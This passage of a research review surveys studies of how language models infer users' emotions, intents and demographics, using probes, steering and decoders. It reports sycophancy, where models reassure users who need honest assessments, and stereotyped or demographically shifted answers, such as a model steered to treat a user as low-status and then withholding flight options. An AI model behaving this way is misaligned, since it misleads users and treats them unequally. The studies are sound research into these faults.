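On the real monologues, gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, was about as close as the observers were to the speakers' own ratings of how positive or negative they felt. Neither accurately rated how calm or excited the speakers felt. On the acted conversations, the observers did much better than the model. Actors make emotions visible on purpose, and an actor who rates their own emotions from a recording is partly an observer too. The model also had little text to use, since the clips averaged only 11 words.

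Accuracy was much higher when the speaker talked about something personally important. El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B rate each monologue's importance to the speaker from 1 to 5. The model's agreement with the speakers about valence reached 0.8 on the monologues with the highest rating and was near zero on those rated 1 or 2. This suggests that people show more of what they feel when the subject matters to them. But the same model rated the importance and guessed the valence, so the top group may contain the monologues whose valence is easiest for it to guess.

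### More text about the person

A reader who has seen only one post or monologue may just lack information. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave ten reasoning models far more. Eighty American adolescents, many with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts, donated about 2.41 million of their private Instagram messages and filled in eight questionnaires on topics such as online bullying, sleep and how supported they felt. The models predicted the adolescents' answers from the messages.

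The models did better on experiences that show up in messages, such as hostile treatment by peers, than on how the adolescents felt about their relationships. The gap was clearest for social support. The models often treated kind messages from friends as evidence that the adolescent felt supported, even when the adolescent had reported otherwise. A kind message shows that a friend offered support, but the recipient may not have noticed it, believed it or found it enough.

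Ding and colleagues also found that predictions could be close to the reported scores without distinguishing one adolescent from another. For example, if three people report 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale and a model predicts 3 for all of them, its average error is only two-thirds of a point, but its predictions don't show who feels least supported. Average error alone therefore can't show that a model represents any individual accurately, even when its input includes thousands of that person's messages.

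### Changing only who the person is

If a model fills in missing information about a person with what is typical, it may use what it treats as typical of the person's group. Researchers test this with an identity swap. They describe the same event several times, changing only the person's gender, religion, nationality or race, and check whether the model names a different emotion.

In *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024), Flor Miriam Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues told five models to answer as a man or a woman and name the emotion they would feel in events such as a serious argument with someone dear. All five models followed gender stereotypes, with more anger for men and more sadness for women. In *Divine LLaMAs* (2024), they told models to answer as followers of different religions. The models portrayed the main religions of the United States and Europe with more nuance than Hinduism or Buddhism,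 and they refused far more often to answer for Judaism and Islam.

Newer models still change their answers. AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano. They told each model to pretend to be a person of a given age, race and gender, showed it 600 news headlines and asked for ratings of mood, anger, fear, confidence and two other states. They ran each prompt six times with the answer options in different orders, and counted a rating only if at least four runs agreed. Otherwise, a model that tends to pick the first option could seem to respond to identity.

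In 82 of the 84 comparisons with a statistically significant difference between Black and White personas, the models attributed more negative feelings to the Black persona. The difference remained for headlines that had nothing to do with race. For instance, GPT-5.4 mini attributed more negative feelings to a 25-year-old Black man than to a White man of the same age about a false report that a retired spy had confessed to killing Princess Diana. The models also mostly attributed more negative feelings to Asian and female personas, while the effect of age varied.

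The headlines did affect the models' ratings. When the prompt added that a false headline had been proved false, Claude Haiku 4.5's "confident" ratings rose from 22% to 99.6% in a version without personas. But this information did not remove the racial differences. All four models are small and cheap to run, so the strongest models may behave differently.

### Is the difference a stereotype?

A changed answer shows that the model responds to the group label. It doesn't show that the model is wrong, because groups may really differ in the emotions they report. The model's gap therefore needs a human gap beside it, measured with the same events and the same questions:

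error in the gap = (model's rating for group A − model's rating for group B) − (group A's own rating − group B's own rating)

If the result is zero, the model is right about the average difference between the groups, but it may still be wrong about individual members. A model that gives everyone the same answer will also be wrong if the groups differ. AlDahoul and colleagues found strong evidence that race changes the models' answers, but they compared personas with one another, not with ratings from people, so their results can't show how far those answers differ from what Black and White readers would report.

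*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) does use human ratings. They come from an earlier study in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Some of these emotions, such as friendly feelings and guilt, connect people to others, and psychologists call them engaging. Others, such as pride and anger, assert the individual and are called disengaging. Latin Americans said they would express engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans said the reverse.

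The researchers gave the same questions to six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, and told them to answer as people from the United States, Mexico or Chile. They asked each persona each question 190 times. The Latin American personas received their questions in Spanish, as in the human study, and then again in English.

| Pattern in the human ratings | Models that showed it, Spanish prompts for Latin Americans | Models that showed it, English prompts |
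|---|---|---|
| Latin Americans express engaging emotions more than disengaging ones | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| European Americans do the reverse | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Among positive emotions, both groups express engaging ones more | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| That difference is larger for Latin Americans | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Latin Americans express emotions more strongly overall | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

All six models reversed the second row, attributing stronger engaging emotions than disengaging ones to European Americans. This is surprising because earlier research had mostly found that models describe emotion in ways that best fit Western, educated populations. The models' success in the first row means little, because they attributed stronger engaging emotions to everyone. They were most accurate on the pattern that both groups share and least accurate on the differences between the groups.

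The last two rows also show that something other than identity can affect the results of an identity swap. In the main experiment, the Latin American personas differed from the European American one in prompt language as well as nationality. When every prompt was in English, most models got the direction of the differences in those rows right. Part of the models' apparent error about Latin Americans therefore came from prompting in Spanish.

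The models' answers also varied much less than people's. The models gave nearly the same rating each time, and raising the setting that controls randomness made little difference. So even when a model had the right average for a group, it tended to treat the group's members as alike.

### Playing a person and judging one

In all these identity swaps, the model plays someone, which is a different task from judging what another person feels. A model could do badly at one and well at the other. An instruction to pretend to be a 25-year-old Black man contains almost nothing except age, race and gender, and a model may exaggerate these because it treats the instruction as a request for a recognisable character. When a model judges a user's feelings, it usually has the user's own words as well.

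A researcher could test a model's judgment by taking the message about the new job and the lost sleep, adding that the writer is a man or a woman, and asking the model what the writer feels. With messages whose writers had reported their own feelings, the researcher could also check whether the added detail made the model more or less accurate.

Li and colleagues did something similar with the social media posts, telling the models each author's age group, gender and race. This improved the models' agreement with the authors only marginally, so for these posts, at least, knowing the author's group added little to what the models could already infer from the text. The improvement is also an average, so the extra information might, for example, have helped the models with women's posts while making them slightly worse on men's.

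## Recognising what a speaker intends

Knowing how someone feels doesn't settle what they want from a reply. The user who can't sleep before a new job may want tips for falling asleep, reassurance about Monday, or just someone to tell. A person's communicative intent is what they are trying to do by saying something. Researchers have found that models sometimes misjudge this intent, and sometimes represent it correctly but reply as if they hadn't. When the mental state is simple, models usually infer it but have trouble using it.

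### Intents and goals

Communicative intent differs from the goals behind other actions because a speaker usually wants the listener to recognise it. Someone who says "It's cold in here" to get a person beside an open window to close it has failed if the person only agrees that it's cold. By contrast, an observer who sees a woman take flour, eggs and a cake tin out of a cupboard can infer that she plans to bake, whether or not she wants anyone to know.

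Because the same behaviour can fit several explanations, researchers often treat the choice between them as planning in reverse. As *IntentVLM* (2026) describes, the observer assumes that people act roughly rationally and works back to the goals that would make their actions sensible:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how likely the goal was before the observer saw any actions, so an observer who ignores the actions can only guess what people generally want. The middle term depends on what else the person could have done. For example, taking a taxi is much stronger evidence of being in a hurry if the person could have taken a bus. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) therefore uses a language model to generate the alternatives an observer might have in mind.

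### The birdhouse messages

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether models represent communicative intent, using messages in which someone shares something they made. In one pair, a writer who wants recognition opens with "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one," and a writer who wants criticism opens with "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." Both messages end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Kwon made a pair like this for each of 60 objects, using eight phrasings of each intent.

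A probe read the activations of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, at the last token before the reply. Both messages end in the same words, so any difference in the activations there must come from the opening. The probe could still have learned to detect traces of particular words, such as "flaws". To check for this, Kwon trained it on seven of the eight pairs of phrasings, tested it on the remaining pair, and repeated this for each pair. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.48 on the unseen phrasings, where guessing would score about 0.50. The probe scored 0.74 at layer 6 and 1.00 at layer 24. Probes also reached 1.00 in five other open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

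The blunt messages contain a request and the proud ones don't, so the probe might have detected only the request. Kwon therefore rewrote the proud openings as requests too, such as a request to celebrate and give no notes. The best probes still scored at least 0.95 in the four models tested, compared with 0.69 for word counts. Probes scored 0.99 on two models that had only been pretrained. This fits Andreas's argument that predicting text is enough for a model to represent the person who wrote it.

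However, word counting is a weak text baseline because it treats "flaws" and "weak points" as unrelated. The static embeddings that Barenholtz used would place them close together, but Kwon didn't try such embeddings as a baseline for intent. Although the experiment rules out memorised wording, part of the probe's success could come from simple associations between words with similar meanings. The rise from 0.74 to 1.00 suggests that the model's layers add something beyond those associations, but it doesn't show how much.

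### When the writer doesn't state the intent

In a harder version, the writer opens with only a context for the birdhouse (it is a birthday present for their mother, or it is going into a portfolio) and never says what sort of reply they want. Across the six models, probes distinguished writers who wanted recognition from those who wanted criticism with 0.87–0.95 accuracy, compared with 0.65 for word counts.

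A birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so the probe might have been detecting warmth rather than intent. To test this, Kwon wrote messages for all four combinations of context (warm or neutral) and intent (wanting recognition or criticism). A probe trained only on the warm messages can't learn to tell the intents apart by warmth, because all of those messages are warm. On the neutral messages, it scored 0.83 in Qwen-3B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. Training on neutral messages and testing on warm ones gave 0.75–0.80. The directions for intent and warmth were also nearly orthogonal. The control is convincing for Qwen but less so for Llama, since 0.63 isn't far above guessing.

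Models also represented whether writers who described a difficulty wanted a solution or someone to listen, though the writers did not say which. Probes distinguished the two groups with an accuracy of 0.71–0.86, compared with 0.57 for word counts.

Kwon wrote these messages and decided what each one was meant to convey, so they don't record what any real person intended. Someone who has built a birdhouse for their mother may well want to hear about a loose nail before she unwraps it. The probes therefore show that models represent what people usually want in such a situation, but a good template would also contain that information. The probe correctly classified all 23 less formulaic messages that Kwon also tried, including one about a first five-kilometre run, but Kwon had written those too.

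### Representing a wish without acting on it

A probe could perfectly detect a writer's wish for recognition, but Qwen-3B gave recognition in only 65% of its replies and offered unrequested feedback in the rest. When Kwon steered the model toward recognition by adding a direction for intent at layer 30, the share of replies that gave it rose to 98%.

| Model | Honours the wish for recognition by default | Honours it under steering |
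|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The last three models show little gap, so not every model fails to act on an intent it represents. Where the gap exists, it doesn't seem to depend on the scoring method. Kwon first scored replies with a list of phrases that offer feedback. Three people, including Kwon, then judged 60 replies without knowing which were steered. By their majority vote, steering raised the share of Qwen-3B's replies to the proud writers that honoured the wish from 71% to 100%.

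Telling Qwen-3B plainly what the writer wanted worked almost as well as steering, raising the figure from 65% to 93%. A vague instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45%, apparently because the model interpreted it as an instruction to be more helpful.

At the strength that produced these gains, steering also suppressed criticism that writers had explicitly requested. In the two smaller Qwen models, the share of replies to these requests that contained feedback fell from about 80% to about 10%. Kwon argues that the direction doesn't simply control whether a reply contains feedback, because it is nearly orthogonal to the direction that separates replies with feedback from those without it. In the Qwen models, however, steering largely had that effect. None of 48 random directions of the same size had as large an effect, but on Qwen-3B the closest scored 13,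 compared with 14 for the learned direction. For the contrast between listening and solving, random directions did as well as the learned one.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a similar gap between beliefs and actions in games. It argues that if an accurate estimate is easy to read from a model's activations but the model's actions don't fully reflect it, the model has failed to use available information, whatever the reason. According to the paper, this conclusion changes little if the model itself holds the information in a different form from the probe's direction.

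Kwon worked alone and tested small open models on constructed messages, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current commercial assistant misses a user's intent. Following the speaker's wish also isn't always the best reply, since the proud builder might be glad to learn that the roof will leak.

### Sycophancy and wrong assumptions about users

Kwon's models gave criticism to people who wanted praise. Assistants also make the opposite mistake, known as social sycophancy, of reassuring people who need an honest assessment. Earlier work on what models infer about users mostly concerned demographics, such as age and gender. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether models reassure people because they assume people want reassurance.

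The researchers elicited these assumptions in two ways. In the open version, a model read a message and gave the three most likely descriptions of the user, with a probability for each. In one message, a user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets. GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 that the user was annoyed by the restrictions and 0.3 that the user was looking for justification. In the scored version, the model rated nine assumptions from 0 to 1, including that the user is right, wants validation, wants emotional support or wants information.

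"Seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase in the open answers for three collections of personal questions, while the most frequent phrases for a collection of ordinary chatbot requests were mostly about creative writing. Three human annotators rated the same nine assumptions for 90 messages. The best models agreed with them moderately, scoring about 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

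A model's description of its assumptions may be unrelated to what drives its replies. To check, Cheng and colleagues trained probes on the activations of two Llama models to predict the scores, then steered along the probes' directions. Steering toward assumptions such as "wants validation" made replies more validating, while steering toward "wants information" or "wants practical help" made them less so. Steering directly on sycophancy reduced it about as much as steering on assumptions did, but in the worst case it cut a measure of overall reply quality by more than half, whereas steering on assumptions lowered that measure by about 10% at most.

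This is good evidence that these directions influence sycophancy, at least in the Llama models. It is weaker evidence that the stated assumptions are the usual cause of sycophancy, because adding a direction can change a reply even if the model normally produces that reply in some other way. Steering had little effect on whether models accepted false claims about trivia or cancer, and steering toward "wants objectivity" unexpectedly made replies more evasive. Just asking a model for its assumptions could make its next reply more sycophantic, so the questions can change the behaviour they are meant to explain.

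To compare the assumptions with what users want, the researchers asked crowdworkers what kind of support people look for when they send certain messages. The table shows the share of crowdworkers who chose validation or emotional support over information.

| Messages | Sent to a person | Sent to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 48 messages written to hint at a wish for validation | 94% | 58% |
| 50 forum posts asking "Am I in the wrong?" | 68% | 54% |

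The models' average score for "wants validation" was above 0.72. Because that score isn't a share of people, the researchers also counted the messages for which a model rated supportive assumptions above informational ones. By that count, the models still assumed that users wanted support more often than people did when they imagined writing to an AI. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models learn from conversations between people and don't adjust for what people expect from an AI.

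The size of that difference is uncertain because the two groups answered different questions. One group said what they would expect if they asked an AI the question, and the other said what the asker was seeking from a person. A further test changed little except whether annotators saw a "message" or a "user message to an AI", and they again expected more information and practical help from an AI. Even so, more than half of the crowdworkers wanted support from the AI in both rows. Assuming a wish for support is right more often than not on these messages, but it is a mistake to apply that assumption too widely. Nobody asked the people who wrote the forum posts what they wanted.

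### From a mental state to an action

The gap between inferring a mental state and using that inference also appears when models predict what other people will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories, each with three questions. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying would be reasonable. Mary can't see into the can, so she doesn't know and will pay, which is reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on every question. The researchers later added newer models to the evaluation, including GPT-5.

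| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Scores far below 50% mean that a model consistently makes the mistake of answering as if Mary knew what the reader knows. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning discussed the danger of the snake at length but did not mention that the neighbour couldn't know about it.

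To find out why the models failed, Gu and colleagues put the first question and the model's own answer to it into the prompt for the later questions. If the model had misjudged what Mary knows, repeating its answer should not help. GPT-4o's accuracy on what she will do rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude's rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. In most of these failures, then, the model could infer what Mary knows but didn't use it to predict what she would do. The reminder also gave the models a hint that her knowledge matters, which they had not been taking into account. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o judged only 42.2% of the actions correctly.

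Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found the same pattern in newer tests of three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. On the *SimpleToM* stories, Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so the size of the gap depends partly on the procedure. In the newer tests, a reminder raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Examples with answers raised it to 66.0% but lowered the model's accuracy on whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%, so progress on one use of a mental state may not carry over to another.

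Reminders help less in stories where characters' mental states change over several scenes. On DynToM, a benchmark of such stories, Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the correct mental states, so the models didn't have to infer them. Overall accuracy rose only from 36% to 42% for Qwen, from 20% to 22% for Llama and from 13% to about 15% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B.

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real counselling and persuasion conversations. After reading part of a conversation, GPT-5 picked the right description of a speaker's mental state at least 93% of the time. When it saw only the descriptions and had to pick what was said next from four options, it scored 15–17%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the 14 models did similarly badly on this second task, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 80–87%. A professional counsellor answered all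 20 sampled questions correctly.

The low scores probably make models look weaker than they are. GPT-4o wrote the wrong options to resemble the right one, and a score below chance suggests that models were especially likely to choose some of them. The human checkers often disagreed about the options, and the researchers discarded nearly half of these questions. GPT-5 scored between 62% and 95% when the wrong options came from unrelated conversations, but a model can find the right answer to those questions by matching the topic.

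### From an action to a goal

A model with a coherent theory of mind should be able to predict people's actions from what they want and infer what they want from their actions. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this in late 2024 with two puzzles that have the same logic. In one, a character chooses between a nearby box and a basket about 50 steps away, either of which may hold fruit he likes. In the other, he chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90.

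GPT-4o's predictions looked sensible in each puzzle, but those for one correlated only 0.48 with the equivalent predictions for the other. Its inferences about beliefs correlated fairly well between puzzles (0.78), while those about desires hardly did (0.18). Some of the difference between puzzles may be reasonable, since waiting 85 minutes is a bigger nuisance than walking 50 steps. But that can't explain why, within a single puzzle, GPT-4o didn't reliably predict an action from the desires and beliefs it had inferred from that same action.

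Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested newer models on inferring a goal as evidence accumulates. An agent stacks blocks, delivers packages or moves containers around a dock, and the model sees some of its actions and a list of possible goals, about 14 on average. The researchers compared the models with a conventional program that works out the landmarks of each goal, meaning the steps that anyone pursuing it must take, and then computes

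score of a goal = landmarks observed so far ÷ all landmarks for that goal

An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for the highest score.

| | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% |

GPT-4o did about as well as the program after seeing a tenth of the actions, but it did not improve after seeing all of them, as we would expect from a model that relies on which goals are generally plausible and makes little use of what the agent does. Here the model fails at inferring the goal. GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B did use the evidence, and GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model, used it better. GPT-OSS-20B's early score overstates how well it did, because it named about five goals at that stage,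 but by the end it had narrowed them to 1.3 on average.

These tests measure whether a model revises its guess as evidence comes in, which it would have to do to understand a particular person. But the agents in the tests are programs with one fixed goal, and every action the model sees is accurate. People change their minds, pursue several goals at once and sometimes ask for honest criticism when they hope for praise.

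## What models infer about their own users

People rarely describe themselves to an AI assistant, but their messages often contain clues. Someone who mentions a flat in Lyon and then asks what a dollar is worth probably wants the answer in euros. Researchers use the term "user model" for a language model's inferences about the person it is talking to. These inferences can improve a reply, but they can be wrong, and users seldom see them. They are also hard to study, because a probe that seems to detect a user model may only be detecting obvious clues in the text.

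### The dashboard study

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out to show chatbot users what the system had inferred about them. They studied age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in Llama-2-Chat, a 13-billion-parameter assistant model from Meta. To get conversations in which the user's attribute was known, they assigned one to GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat and had them play the user. This produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each attribute.

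The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe. A reading probe used the activations at the end of an added sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", which prompts the model to infer a trait of the user. A control probe used the activations at the end of the user's own message. The reading probes were right in 94–98% of conversations and the control probes in 91–96%.

Steering with the control probes changed the model's answers as intended in 93–100% of tests, depending on the attribute. In one example, a user asked about transport to Hawaii, and the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set the user's inferred socioeconomic status to low, the model said no direct flights were available.

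The dashboard displayed the probes' readings during a chat and let users change them. With 19 real users, the readings were right 78% of the time after six turns, and less often for women. Accuracy was much higher on role-played conversations, probably in part because role-players make their attributes unusually obvious.

### How much the text gives away

A model playing a teenager is likely to mention homework or exams, so a program could identify the user's age by counting words, without access to Llama's activations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained such a program on the same role-played conversations. It counts words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters, and contains no language model.

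| Attribute | Word counts (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores the same as word counts to within the margin of error, and every control probe scores slightly below them. The shuffled-label control from the studies of belief would not have revealed this problem.

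Garg recommends comparing any probe score with two reference points. The floor is the text baseline, which here is the accuracy of the word counts. The ceiling is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's share of it is

U = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If U is 0, the probe does no better than the simple text features, and if U is 1, it recovers everything the input can reveal. Garg couldn't measure the ceiling for these conversations and set it to 1, the highest possible value. For gender, the reading probe's result is

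U = (0.94 − 0.92) ÷ (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 ÷ 0.08 = 0.25

(Garg gets 0.27 from unrounded figures.) For comparison, a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 predicts the map coordinates of places around the world from their names, with a score of 0.91. Using only the spelling of the names gives a floor of 0.61, so U is 0.30 ÷ 0.39, or 0.77. The raw score is a little lower than the one for gender, but the result is much better evidence that the model adds information beyond what is in the text.

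U is also unstable when the headroom is this small. It would have been about 0.38 if the gender probe had scored one percentage point higher, and about 0.13 if it had scored one point lower. For education, U is negative because the probe scored below the floor. Garg therefore puts more weight on the direct comparison in the table than on U for these four attributes.

The clues come from what the role-played users write, since the program was about as accurate (0.91–0.98) when it saw only their side of the conversation. When Garg trained the program on users played by GPT-3.5 and tested it on users played by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to 0.76–0.90 for the three attributes with data from both models. Evidently, some of the clues it had learned came from the writing style of the model playing the user and had little to do with the attribute.

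Llama-2-Chat may still have a user model. If it inferred each user's gender, a probe would also reach about 0.94 accuracy on these conversations, because the gender is so easy to tell. To test this, researchers need conversations where a careful reader could infer the user's traits but word counts can't predict them. Garg's analysis of probes for true and false statements gives a clearer result. When probes and word counts were both trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the probes were right 97% of the time and the word counts 49%. A similar test for age might train on teenagers who write about school and test on teenagers who write about cooking.

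### What steering adds

Word counts can't explain the Hawaii example, because the answer changed while the question stayed the same. Steering along the probes' directions therefore affects something Llama-2-Chat uses. But a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it steers, since the control probes were less accurate than word counts and still steered the answers well.

As in other steering experiments, however, the researchers added a signal that might never occur in an ordinary conversation. The direction may also represent something other than the user's status, such as cheap travel. In a better test, researchers would start with the activations that ordinary clues produce, remove the difference those clues make, and check what happens.

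Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations on the same topics. In one conversation of each pair, the user's messages contained clues to race, gender or age, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or the slang phrase "no cap", while the other used neutral phrases in their place. Neither conversation named a demographic group, and both ended with the same request for five film recommendations.

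For each pair, the researchers measured how much the clues changed the activations at the end of the request:

size of the change = ‖A(with clues) − A(neutral)‖ ÷ ‖A(request alone)‖

Here A stands for the activations, and the double bars denote vector length. The size of this change correlated with how much the recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87 for some groups and models. Clues that a user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while clues that a user was White had no significant effect on any of them.

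The researchers then removed the average direction of the change. In Qwen3-8B, doing this at the highest strength they tried lowered the share of films associated with the user's apparent race by 9 to 13 percentage points. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Telling the model to ignore demographics generally worked less well, and with Mistral it sometimes increased the shift.

This connects ordinary clues to activations and activations to answers, but it doesn't show that the models inferred anyone's race. As Yan and colleagues acknowledge, a clue also introduces a topic. If a user mentions Kwanzaa, a model may suggest films about Black families because it has inferred that the user is Black, or because the conversation was about Kwanzaa. One way to separate these explanations would be to have the user say that a neighbour is celebrating Kwanzaa.

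Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, looked more directly for the model's view of the user. They gave a model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user. They then compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and added these to a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy gave answers similar to the first's.

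Steering with these 128 numbers changed Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the user to the intended value in 78% of tests, compared with 21% for the full activations and 13% for a random direction. The compressed version therefore isolates something the model uses to answer questions about the user. But it doesn't fully separate the attributes, since steering one changed the answers about the other twelve in 37% of cases on average. Holmov and colleagues also found that changing the user's inferred intent changed whether a model refused an identically worded harmful request, so assumptions about intent affect safety as well as flattery.

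Most of this research concerns who the user is. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) instead studies what the user believes over several turns of conversation, because earlier work on belief tracking had focused on stories about other people.

### Decoders that answer questions about the user

A probe needs a fixed list of options, such as four age groups. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research lab Transluce trained decoders that take a model's activations and answer questions in ordinary language, such as what nationality the model infers the user has.

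To train a decoder, the researchers needed to know what the model believed about each user, whether or not the belief was true. They used what they call revealed beliefs, assumptions that show in the model's replies. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, the reply reveals a belief that the user lives in Japan.

The training data covered 80 attributes, from religion to how often someone exercises. For each value of an attribute, a language model wrote instructions to the assistant that revealed that value, such as a note that the user exercises a few times a month. These came with questions whose best answer depended on the attribute, such as how many calories to eat per day. The researchers kept only the examples in which the reply revealed the intended belief, which left about 79,000 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and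 110,000 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

Each decoder began as a copy of the model it was meant to read. The researchers replaced some of the decoder's input with the original model's activations, asked a question about the user and trained the decoder to answer with the revealed belief. They used activations only from the user's question, so that the decoder couldn't reread the instructions. They also left six attributes, including gender and age, out of training to test whether the decoders could handle new ones.

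The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. The 8-billion-parameter decoder identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when researchers asked the model directly. For the larger model, the decoder was right 47% of the time, compared with 26% for asking an open question and 6% for asking a multiple-choice one. Always answering "male" or always answering "female" should score much higher than 6%, so the larger model presumably avoided both answers most of the time. Asking often worked well for less sensitive attributes, so the decoder's advantage was clearest for gender.

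The 61% accuracy may partly reflect how little the conversations reveal about users' gender. For example, one PRISM user asked how to earn extra money to pay off credit card debt, which gives little indication of gender. In one of Garg's controlled experiments, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the input became less informative, but the probe recovered about 80% of the headroom both times. Nobody knows the highest accuracy possible for gender in the PRISM conversations, so we can't tell from the score alone how much the decoder misses.

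The decoder's output matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than it matched the user's actual gender. The decoder also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender. This is a reason to be careful with probes trained on users' true or assigned attributes, like those in the dashboard study. If the model is wrong about a user's gender, a probe that identifies the gender correctly is wrong about what the model believes.

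A decoder could also score well without reading any belief. The decoder is itself a language model, so it might reconstruct parts of the conversation from the activations and make its own inferences from them. Choi and colleagues therefore ran two causal tests.

In one test, the researchers adjusted the activations until the decoder changed its answer, for example from Switzerland to Lebanon, and put the adjusted activations back into the original model. If the decoder reads what the model uses, the model should start to treat the user as Lebanese. This generally worked with a decoder that read every layer. With a decoder that read only one middle layer, the decoder's answer changed but the model's behaviour changed much less, even though the two decoders read attributes about equally well.

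In the other test, the changes didn't come from the decoder. The researchers found small groups of neurons that influenced which country the model assigned to a user, including 14 for France and 8 for South Korea. One user wrote that they couldn't start the day without kimchi stew, then asked for the summary box of a hypothetical Wikipedia article about them. As the researchers increased the activity of the France neurons, the model became more likely to write "France" in the box, and the decoder's answer changed too. This result supports the decoder more strongly because the decoder wasn't trained on changes of this kind.

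The summary box makes the model name a country, even if it might not otherwise have assumed one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which uses the same task to trace user models, describes its dataset as "relatively contrived". The decoder is also difficult to inspect. In a follow-up, *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to first translate the activations into a short list of readable concepts, then answer from that list.

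### Stereotyped clues and stated identities

The kimchi example relies on a stereotype, as many of these test messages do. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether models continue to rely on what users say about themselves when it conflicts with stereotypes.

They used templates to build 14,000 conversations. In each introduction, the user either stated an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status or gave no details. The user then spent six rounds asking about food, drinks, hobbies or their own character. The topics were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup. In the most revealing conversations, the user stated one identity and then raised topics stereotypical of another, such as a man who asked about designing clothes.

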